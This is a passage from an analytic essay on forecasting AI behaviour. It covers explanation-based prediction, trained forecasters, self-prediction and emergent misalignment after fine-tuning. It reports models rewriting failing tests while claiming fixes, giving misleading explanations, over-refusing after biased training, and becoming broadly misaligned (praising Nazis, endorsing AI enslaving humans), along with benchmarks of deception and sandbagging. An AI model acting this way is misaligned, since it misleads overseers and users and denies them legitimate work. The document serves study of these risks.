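An explanation might help because the model has some knowledge of how it decides, or because any sensible discussion of the case would help. To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer. A model's own explanations helped more in all five families, but only slightly. For GPT-5 models, the skill was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. In each family, the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

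Hong and Roth found much the same with questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each target best after reading that target's own reasoning, but another model's reasoning still provided 79% to 98% of the gain. So when two models give the same answer, their reasons usually lead to the same forecast, and the example of the employee who might leave her job is unusual.

The small advantage that remains is statistically clear, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, since the Gemma 3 models show it without reasoning before they answer. But a model could show it without being able to observe its own decision process, because a model that gives great weight to pay will probably also write about pay when it discusses an employee. For forecasting, it doesn't matter which account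 is right. The result is also compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models could hardly predict their own rates of misbehavior, because a reason for one answer is much more specific than an estimate of the model's general conduct.

### When the predictor answers the question itself

A predictor can often do well by working out its own answer and assuming that the target will agree. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with language models that had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. The researchers chose the test texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, however, predictors that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%,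 so they must have predicted the same wrong category as the classifier for at least 40% of its mistakes.

Explanations changed these predictions very little, with small gains for three of the four predictor models and none for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were clearest where the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate another model generally made its forecasts worse.

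Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" stops predictors from answering the question themselves, but it also hides information they need for the task. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only revealed which real category each label stood for, and it scored higher than every real explanation method they tested. Like the quoted sentences in the Wikipedia experiment, it supplied missing information about the task but contained nothing about the target.

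How much an explanation can help also depends on the predictor's own ability. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was right 65.0% of the time without explanations and 76.9% with them, a skill of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%, a skill of 23%. Gemini was more accurate without explanations than Qwen was with them, though the comparison is rough because Gemini made far fewer predictions. A company that wants better forecasts may gain as much from using a better predictor as from asking its system to explain itself.

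Explanations helped weaker predictors partly by correcting a bias toward predicting a changed answer. When the target had kept its original answer, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

Explanations can look more or less useful depending on how much researchers change the question. Most predictors will be right without help if the change is trivial, and the explanation no longer applies if the change is too large. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. This doesn't help us predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, unless we know what weight it would give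 for the bill. Mayne and colleagues found that the skill for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as they allowed the two questions to differ in up to one, three and then five features.

The skill also varied by subject. Averaged over all target models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. In a separate test with written questions about social stereotypes, it was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The high figures may therefore depend on cases made up of a short list of features, where a model's explanation can include the most important ones and the predictor can check whether they have changed.

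In the experiment with students, the gain from explanations ranged from −2 percentage points for questions written by GPT-3.5 to +6 for questions with an added fact. The students did worst on questions that reversed an assumption, such as whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if they had the right size, shape and weight. They correctly predicted 36% of GPT-4's answers to these questions without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanation of the original answer often didn't address the condition that had changed.

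Some other experiments found no benefit from explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023) tested four explanation methods on two small language models, and none improved on the control without explanations when averaged over all topics. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from three tools that read a model's internal activity.

### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also make a forecast worse. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a self-driving car could continue into a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle against active harm, then made the same switch. Anyone who relied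 on either explanation would have wrongly predicted that the model would stay on course again.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman in a management job who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention her race or marital status. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job. Across the income questions, though, explanations were more misleading when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that misleading explanations come more from models' difficulty describing how they weigh important factors than from concealed bias.

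All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is somewhat too strong, because the predictors might have been wrong in some of these cases anyway. Each target also answered each question only once, so some reversals may be due to chance. But for a few models and subjects, explanations clearly made predictions worse overall. On the car dilemmas, the skill for Gemma 3 12B was −30%, with a 95% interval from −45% to −17%.

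Sometimes the predictor reasons well from an accurate explanation, but the target doesn't. In one of the Wikipedia examples, a model's reasoning included the statement that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man named Kusala. The changed question asked who people thought had killed Tugh Temür. After reading the reasoning, GPT-5 mini predicted that the target would find no answer in the passage. The target answered "El Temür", as GPT-5 mini had predicted before seeing the explanation.

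Persuasive explanations also make people more certain. The students' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, although their accuracy barely changed. If these ratings had corresponded to probabilities of 70% without explanations and 90% with them, the students' log loss would have risen from 0.68 to 0.91, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving even odds on every question. A forecaster who reads an explanation should therefore raise her probabilities no more than the measured gain in accuracy justifies.

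### From single answers to agents

In all these experiments, the predictor sees the exact question that the target will answer next. Someone forecasting the coding agent has this advantage only for its first action. After that, what the agent reads depends on which files it opens and what its commands return. Even if the agent's explanation of an earlier job shows exactly how it chooses between searching the code and reading the log, the forecaster still has to predict what the agent will find.

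The changes were also small. Two patients who differ in age and cholesterol are much more alike than two bug reports, which may concern different parts of a program and mention hundreds of details. The skill already falls when a few more features change, so we should expect an explanation of last month's jobs to help less, though we can't tell from these results how much less.

The experiments also did not test Vinge's problem of predicting a system that is better than the forecaster at its task. On the six datasets with known outcomes, the target models were right between 39% and 68% of the time on average, and many of their answers were hardly better than guesses. GPT-5.2's answers were no harder to predict than those of much smaller models. Explanations might help much less than they did in these experiments when the forecaster is a club player and the system is a chess engine, because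 she may not be able to tell when the reason for one move applies to another position.

The targets had no obvious reason to misrepresent how they decided, either. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would still help if a model stood to gain by hiding its reasons. The coding agent might be in that position if its training had rewarded it for passing tests by any means. If it changed the test but said it had "fixed the rounding error", the company would expect another repair.

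## Models trained to forecast other models or themselves

A company that can't rely on its agent's explanations can try training a second model to predict the agent's behavior from a large record of what the agent did. The second model can use anything in the record that correlates with later behavior, including patterns that a human reader would miss, even if the agent's reasons remain unknown.

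In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) call such a model a Behavior Forecaster. The targets are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. The forecaster reads one finished run (the question, the reasoning and the answer) and estimates what the target would do in further runs.

### Two forecasts from one run

The first forecast is rerun consistency, the chance that the target would give the same answer again. To get correct values for training, Levy and colleagues ran the target ten times on each question. If eight runs answer "true" and two answer "false", each "true" run gets the value 7/9, because seven of the other nine runs agree with it, and each "false" run gets 1/9. Runs agree if their final answers match, even if their reasoning differs. When the value is low, the naive forecast "same answer as last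 time" will often fail on that question.

The second forecast is of counterfactual sensitivity, which measures how much the answer depends on each part of the question. Levy and colleagues removed one part, such as a sentence, and ran the target ten more times. If the target gave its usual answer in nine of ten runs before the change and three of ten afterwards, the sensitivity is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. They used only questions on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed, so that ordinary randomness wouldn't look like an effect of the removal.

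The questions came from three datasets. FEVEROUS tests whether a model can judge if evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, RuleTaker tests whether it can judge if a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and TreeCut contains mathematical word problems, some of which have no answer. The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose training data is public. Levy and colleagues also used a smaller target, Qwen3.5-2B, but only on FEVEROUS and RuleTaker, because its reasoning on TreeCut was too long for their equipment.

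Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target's own network. Levy and colleagues add a small extra network, called a head, that turns the copy's internal activity into a number between 0 and 1, and then train both together. For rerun consistency, the head combines information from the whole run into one number. For sensitivity, it gives a number for every part of the question. Language models process text from left to right, so the network's activity on the question can't reflect the reasoning or the answer that follows. Levy and colleagues therefore paste a second copy of the question after the answer and take the scores from there. Because the forecaster writes no text, a forecast takes far less computation than running the target again.

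For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and estimated the same numbers without any training on the target, each using the best of three prompts. The table shows rank correlations, which measure how well the forecasts put the cases in the right order (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

| Target and forecast | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
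| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| OLMo-3-7B, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| OLMo-3-7B, sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.672 |

The advantage is large for rerun consistency and small for OLMo's sensitivity, where the 95% interval for the lead over Opus is 0.01 to 0.07. Two simpler methods did much worse on OLMo. The probability OLMo assigned to its final answer correlated at 0.129 with rerun consistency, and its attention to each part of the question correlated at 0.160 with sensitivity.

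Ordinary correlations give a rough estimate of the trained forecaster's skill over always predicting the average. After the best linear rescaling, it would be about 44% for OLMo's rerun consistency, against 29% for Opus and 13% for GPT-5.4. Some of this skill comes from knowing which dataset a question belongs to, and Levy and colleagues report no baseline that predicts each dataset's own average. But ten runs measure consistency only roughly, so even a perfect forecaster would score below 1. If the true chance of a repeat is 70%, the share of repeats among nine other runs is typically off by 15 percentage points.

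### What the forecaster uses

Levy and colleagues also trained versions that saw less of each run, or that began without the target's knowledge. These are their rank correlations for OLMo:

| Version | Rerun consistency | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question, reasoning and answer | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Question and answer | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Question only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Whole run, but starting from a random network | 0.477 | 0.534 |
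| Whole run, but training only the head | 0.475 | 0.245 |

Removing the reasoning lowers the correlation a lot for rerun consistency, from 0.568 to 0.316, but hardly at all for sensitivity, from 0.723 to 0.714. Levy and colleagues write that removing it "hurts both tasks substantially", which is inconsistent with their sensitivity result. They trained each version only once, so a difference of 0.009 could easily be chance.

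The sensitivity forecaster may be working through the question itself, as many predictors in the explanation experiments did. If a conclusion follows from three of the forty listed facts, removing one of the three will probably change the answer, whatever the target wrote before answering. That would also explain why the untrained readers came so close. It is less clear how much the answer helps, because the version that saw only the question also lacked the second copy of the question, so it had to score each sentence before reading the later ones.

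On rerun consistency, a forecaster that saw only the question (0.348) did slightly better than Opus and GPT-5.4, which saw the whole run. Training on a few thousand questions from the same sources apparently helped more than reading the run carefully. Even a network that started from random values, with no earlier training on English, reached 0.477. Part of what it learned must be fairly simple, perhaps something like the length of the reasoning, though Levy and colleagues didn't check this.

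### New tasks and larger systems

A forecaster that has learned patterns in its training questions may fail on other questions. Levy and colleagues tested this by training on two datasets and forecasting on the third, first with no further training and then after up to about 600 training steps on that dataset. The table compares the results for OLMo's rerun consistency with those of the untrained readers.

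| Dataset | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | After further training | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVEROUS | 0.580 | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 | 0.537 |
| RuleTaker | 0.627 | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.069 | 0.245 |
| TreeCut | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.193 | −0.043 | 0.058 |

On RuleTaker, the forecaster that had never seen such questions could not rank the runs at all, although its ordinary correlation was 0.238, so it did capture something about the extreme cases. On FEVEROUS, both untrained readers did more than twice as well. Its sensitivity forecasts held up better on new kinds of questions, with correlations from 0.368 to 0.650, but were still worse than those of both untrained readers on every dataset. The trained forecaster is therefore the better choice on familiar questions, but a general-purpose model is usually better on a new kind of question.

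In the first column, the forecaster's lead on reruns comes mainly from RuleTaker. Opus did slightly better on FEVEROUS, and no method did well on TreeCut.

Smaller changes hurt the forecaster's performance less. When Levy and colleagues held out only the numerical claims in FEVEROUS, the forecaster still beat both readers without further training, scoring 0.311 on reruns against 0.223 for GPT-5.4. They also retrained the sensitivity forecaster for the related task of predicting whether a hint in the prompt had changed the target's answer. On types of hint it hadn't seen, it scored 0.800, against 0.768 for Opus.

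The company's coding agent would constantly encounter new kinds of bugs, so it would need a forecaster with much broader training. Levy and colleagues say the same about deployment in general, but collecting the data would take a lot of compute. Their rerun data took at least 45,000 runs (ten for each of 4,500 questions). Bjarnason and colleagues measured 426,000 tokens per run for coding agents, so the same number of runs would use about 19 billion tokens. Measuring sensitivity takes far more runs, because the test questions had 58 removable parts on average and each part needs ten runs of its own.

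The forecaster starts as a copy of the target, so building one requires access to the target's internal parameters, which outside auditors of most commercial models don't have. The forecaster is also as large as the target, so it needs more compute as the target grows, although it still needs only one pass over each run. The method suits very capable systems in one respect, because the forecaster starts with everything the target knows, whereas Vinge's club player is weaker than the engine she tries to predict. Results from models with two and seven billion parameters don't show how much this helps with a frontier system. The method also assumes that each run ends in one short answer that a program can compare with others, but two repairs of the same bug may differ in every line and both be correct.

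### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Levy and colleagues used exam-like questions and removed parts of them mechanically. Karvonen and colleagues, whose test of tools for reading a model's internal activity found no benefit, collected more varied cases. They took prompts mostly from real ChatGPT conversations and had a target model answer each one 30 times. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and picked out a behavior that seemed unexpected. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred after each edit.

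In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 11. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, even though it described each step of the arithmetic correctly. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

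Each experiment gives a forecaster the yes-or-no question of whether a certain edit changes how often the behavior occurs. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They left out everything in between, which makes the questions easier than those a company would face. But the investigator had thought all the ineffective edits worth testing, so they were not obviously irrelevant.

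An outside model could answer many of these questions just by reading the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 73% of the time on Gemma's behavior, compared with 53% for always answering "yes", which gives it a skill of about 44%.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to answer such questions about themselves. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 examples from investigations by Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated its own behavior, so it learned nothing from a stronger model. They scored both with AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen effective edit than to a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing scores 0.5. Both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which scored 0.81 on Gemma. The result also held for conversations from a different source, an automated tool designed to provoke bad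 behavior.

Training helped most when the cause of the behavior was vague. On those questions, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 0.822. Neither was clearly better overall, so a model with eight billion parameters did about as well at this kind of forecast as a frontier model. Nobody knows how much better a forecaster could do, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the edited prompt.

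A harder test used hints, which the training examples hadn't targeted. In one version, a user asked who was at fault in a personal story from Reddit and gave his own opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The answer changed in half the cases, so always giving the same reply would score 50%.

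| Target and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that its answer would change, and the larger model almost never did. After training, the larger model still said "no" too often, missing 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict. Its AUROC was better than its accuracy suggests, so lowering the threshold for "yes" would produce better forecasts from the same model.

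### Why trained explanations misled strong predictors

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain why they had behaved as they did by reproducing the investigator's report, which listed the causes, the edits that supported them and the ideas that had failed. Other models then used these explanations to predict the effects of edits, in the two-round design described in the previous section.

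The explanations the models wrote before this training did not help the predictors. Those they wrote afterwards helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the style the models had learned. The new explanations were confident and specific, and often wrong. A weak predictor that could do little with a long conversation gained from any reasonable suggestion about the cause. A strong one already predicted well from the conversation, so accepting a wrong suggestion hurt its predictions more.

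In the hint test, the trained Qwen3-8B named the user's opinion as a cause of its verdict 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference. Its explanations therefore gave almost no information about which verdicts depended on the user. The larger model distinguished the two cases better, naming the opinion 61% of the time when it had changed the verdict and 31% when it had not.

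Mayne and colleagues found that ordinary explanations help, but most of their cases were short lists of features. Karvonen and colleagues chose behavior because it was surprising, and it came from conversations where dozens of details might have caused it. The coding agent's mistakes are more like the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

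A model might forecast its own behavior better than any outsider can, because it can draw on its own internal processing. Researchers call this privileged access. Accurate self-prediction doesn't prove that a model has it, since an outsider with the same evidence might do equally well. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues argued in *Looking Inward* that language models can learn about themselves by introspection, and used a test that has since become standard. They trained a model and a second model on the same data about the first, then checked whether the first predicted itself better than the second predicted it.

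Results since then have been mixed, according to Karvonen and colleagues. On questions about hints, Binder's group found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves, but Belinda Li and colleagues found one with a different pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues tested that pair on their more varied questions. They trained one copy of each model on 23,944 examples about itself and another copy on the same number about the other model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that on such varied questions a model needs more data to learn its general habits before any private knowledge can show.

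Levy and colleagues report a related result for models that weren't trained to forecast. When OLMo read its own runs and estimated how it would behave, its best correlations were 0.226 for sensitivity and 0.159 for rerun consistency. Opus and GPT-5.4 did far better with the same runs. OLMo is much weaker at interpreting runs, so this doesn't prove that it lacks private knowledge about itself, but any such knowledge didn't make up for the difference.

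Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found better evidence that a model's self-forecasts depend on its own processing. They started from the practical problem that training a model to predict its own behavior also changes that behavior, so the training examples soon describe an earlier version of the model. Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answered A to an exam question with a hint and B without it. The training example teaches it to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If training has meanwhile made it ignore the hint, it answers B either way, and the correct forecast is "no change".

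Guo and colleagues compared the trained model's forecasts with its behavior before and after training, in cases where the two behaviors differed. During training, they had added a penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. With this penalty, the forecasts matched the model's new behavior 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for judgments of Reddit stories that a prompt framed in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. The training examples had taught the model to describe its old behavior, but its forecasts more often matched its new behavior. Without the penalty, the behavior changed much more, and the forecasts matched the old behavior better.

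The training examples could even come from a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on examples from Llama, although the correct answers for Llama agreed with those for Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen's forecasts still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

They also studied how the model makes its forecast by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. Copies that shifted the model's answer also shifted its forecast in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across the places they tried. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty forecasts its answer partly by computing it.

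In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense exam questions while training it to forecast its behavior on real ones. It then forecast its behavior on the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, though its training had included no forecasts about them. On nonsense questions it had never seen, its accuracy was 79.8%. A version without the nonsense training predicted these answers only at chance.

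None of these tests compares the model with an outsider that has equally good data about the model's current behavior. The version that performed at chance had less information, because it had never seen the nonsense answers. The results show that a model's self-forecasts can follow its behavior as it changes. They don't contradict the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that an outsider with the same evidence does just as well. The difference in questions may also matter, because a model can more easily work out internally which letter it would choose on an exam question than how often it would make a certain mistake in a page of free text.

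The choice between an outside forecaster and a self-forecasting agent depends on how often the company changes its agent. An outside forecaster has no incentive to hide anything, but the company has to collect new data whenever it updates the agent. A self-forecasting agent might not need new data after a small update, as long as its forecasts remain honest. But Guo and colleagues trained each model on a single type of cue, and they don't know whether broader training would have the same effect.

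### Forecasting an agent's next actions

All these forecasts concern answers or rates. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual actions. Their agents moved around a grid with walls and colored blocks, choosing from six actions at each step. Ten of the agents followed fixed scripts, such as patrolling along the outer wall or carrying a green block to a corner. In a second version, people played the same roles in their own way.

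The ROTE method treats an agent as a short computer program. A language model reads the moves so far and writes many Python programs that might have produced them. Programs that fit the moves get more weight, and the best ones make the forecast by weighted vote. Once the programs exist, predicting further steps takes almost no time. The table shows average accuracy over roughly the next ten actions.

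| Method | Scripted agents | Human players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 17% | 17% |
| Inferring the agent's beliefs and goals | 20% | 16% |
| Asking a language model for the next action | 34% | 18% |
| Weighted programs | 52% | 33% |

Compared with asking a language model directly, the programs had a skill of about 28% for scripted agents and 19% for people. The method that inferred beliefs and goals, a version of Dennett's intentional stance, was hardly better than guessing. All the methods used small language models with at most 16 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably do better. Human forecasters did about as well as the programs overall, but were better at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks, and worse at predicting some repetitive patterns.

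Jha and colleagues didn't test the simplest baselines, which predict that the agent will take its most common action or repeat its last one. These might be hard to beat. An agent that walks back and forth along a corridor of ten cells makes nine moves in each direction, so a forecaster who always predicts the last move again is right eight times in nine. To rule out that their method only exploits repetition, Jha and colleagues measured how its accuracy correlated with how often an agent repeated actions (0.06) or returned to the same situation (0.30). These correlations show little about how well a forecast based on repetition would have done. The ten-step average also doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls for predictions further ahead.

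Another test was to predict which tool, out of 19, a language-model agent would use next while doing household chores in a simulator. The programs again beat the other methods. But requiring them to follow a strict script made the forecasts much worse, though it had done little harm with the scripted agents. A language-model agent reacts to what it finds in a room, and a fixed routine doesn't account for this. The test covered only one action near the end of each run, so it doesn't show whether the method could predict such an agent's actions throughout a whole job.

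Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, trained agents to forecast their own next actions. They wanted better agents, so they measured task success rather than forecast accuracy. On simulated science experiments, an agent with ordinary training succeeded 64.5% of the time. Also training it to predict its current action raised this to 66.5%, and adding the next two actions raised it to 72.5%. Predicting four actions ahead worked slightly worse than predicting two. Yu and colleagues explain that later actions depend more and more on what the agent sees in between, which the forecast can't include.

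Some indirect evidence suggests that the forecasts were informative. Yu and colleagues trained a separate forecaster on the agent's runs and used its predictions to choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate of an agent partway through ordinary training from 62.5% to 70.0%. It made no real difference for the agent that had already learned to forecast (73.5% and 73.0%), presumably because that agent already used the same information.

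These forecasters learned only from successful runs. Yu and colleagues needed this restriction because agents that also learned to predict failed runs soon stopped earning any reward. But it means that the forecasts describe what the agent does when it succeeds. In a test of airline customer service, 38% of the tasks required the agent to leave the booking database unchanged, usually by refusing a request. Early in training, the agent succeeded on 52% of these tasks but only 8.9% of the tasks that required a change, so the successful runs were mostly refusals. The agent learned to expect refusals and began to refuse requests it should have carried out, and its overall success rate fell from 26.2% to 16.2%.

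The company could make the same mistake with its own records. If it keeps full logs only of jobs that passed every test, a forecaster trained on them will have few examples of the agent getting stuck. Every job in which the agent rewrote a failing test will also count as an ordinary success.

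## Forecasting how training will change a model's behavior

Suppose the company trains the next version of its coding agent on the jobs that passed every test. In some of those jobs the agent passed by rewriting the test, so anyone who reads the logs can guess that the new version will do this more often. It is much harder to guess whether the same training will change how the agent answers customers or how honestly it reports on its work. The new version doesn't exist yet, so the forecaster can't run it or study its past behavior, and has only the old model and the training data.

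The naive forecast is that training a model on a narrow task changes how it does that task and little else. Researchers reported an exception in 2025.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they continued training the finished model on a smaller set of new examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with programming, each followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as one would expect. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With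 the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example for educational purposes. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. They suggest that it depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the examples.

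Owain Evans, who supervised the work, gave a possible explanation in an interview with Filan (2025). Training can make the model more likely to write code that secretly harms the user by making the assistant's whole character somewhat more malicious, which also affects its other answers. Once the model almost always writes insecure code, training no longer pushes its character in that direction, so it still gives mostly normal answers elsewhere. Evans added that nobody really knows why the rate is 20%. His group had found the effect by accident while testing whether models could describe their own habits.

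### Whether anyone could have expected it

Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. He also said his group had run "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without knowing it, and they did not expect it. Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues write in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the experts Evans's group surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

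The article by Betley and colleagues doesn't give the number of people surveyed or their answers, so we can't calculate a score. Experts who gave the result probabilities of 5% and 0.1% would both have been surprised, but their log losses would be 3.0 and 6.9. The result also became famous partly because it was surprising, so the survey is a poor guide to how well the same experts would forecast an ordinary training run.

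Alignment researchers had already disagreed about how predictable such effects are. Some argued that large models mostly generalize the way a naive person would expect from the training examples, and pointed out that models trained on human feedback had learned to do what people meant, not only what they literally asked for. Emergent misalignment looks like a counterexample, but a defender of this view could reply that we would also distrust a person who secretly put security flaws in other people's code.

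Others say they had expected some kind of strange generalization, because current training methods give developers little control over what a model learns, but that they wouldn't have predicted this particular form. Their critics answer that the form is informative, since the misaligned models behave more like cartoon villains, which are common in the text the models learned from, than like alien minds. The first group replies that the next surprise will take some other form, so explaining this one doesn't help much.

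Neither view is easy to score. "Something odd will happen" is almost certain to come true if researchers try enough datasets, so it is a useful test only if its supporters also say how often. "What a naive person would expect" counts as a forecast only if someone writes it down before seeing the result.

### How large the effect is

Some critics doubt that there was much to predict. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed out that the 20% comes from questions the researchers selected. On questions they fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%, hardly more than the 5.2% for a GPT-4o model that had only learned to comply with harmful requests. An open Qwen model's rate was only about 4% to 6%.

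Ed Turner and colleagues got much higher rates of misalignment by replacing the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and 99% of their answers made sense, compared with 67% for the Qwen model trained on insecure code. The commenter objected that the training examples now resembled the test questions, because both asked for advice. One of the researchers replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from suggesting that a user murder her husband. For the model trained on extreme sports tips, 90% of the misaligned answers weren't about sport.

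In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran a broader replication. They had models complete 240 sentences with neutral beginnings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models twice each, with different random seeds. Two models showed a significant effect both times and three showed it once, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would have been right in 17 of 24 runs (71%). The two models that showed it both times were very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, so a forecaster who knew that size matters could have done better.

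Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cutoff for a bad answer, and may reflect lost ability rather than changed behavior. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual test finds emergent misalignment in a small model even after training on harmless datasets, and counts some answers that shouldn't qualify. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. Forecasters and testers have to agree on what counts as emergent misalignment before anyone can score a forecast of it.

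### A benchmark for forecasts from training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5,000 forecasting questions with precisely defined outcomes. Each question specifies a target model, a training dataset and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode more common.

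Chen and colleagues found the answers by giving each model 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure mode, asking each question 20 times, both before and after fine-tuning. Exactly one option per question was misaligned. They counted a failure mode as emerging only if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than the same model usually shows after harmless training on subjects such as astronomy or music theory.

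The benchmark has 17 target models and 32 datasets. Ten datasets contain a subtle flaw in one field, such as business advice that praises users' bad ideas. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, most with bad examples mixed in. The test has 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets that the forecasters had not seen in training. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results from older models and wants to forecast how a stronger one will behave.

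The failure mode emerged in 95 of these 426 cases, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. A more informative baseline ignores the new dataset and predicts from how often each failure mode emerged in the training set. The table gives each method's AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecast | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Target model forecasts itself | 0.448 |
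| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Lookup of the failure mode's past rate | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a fitted formula | 0.801 |

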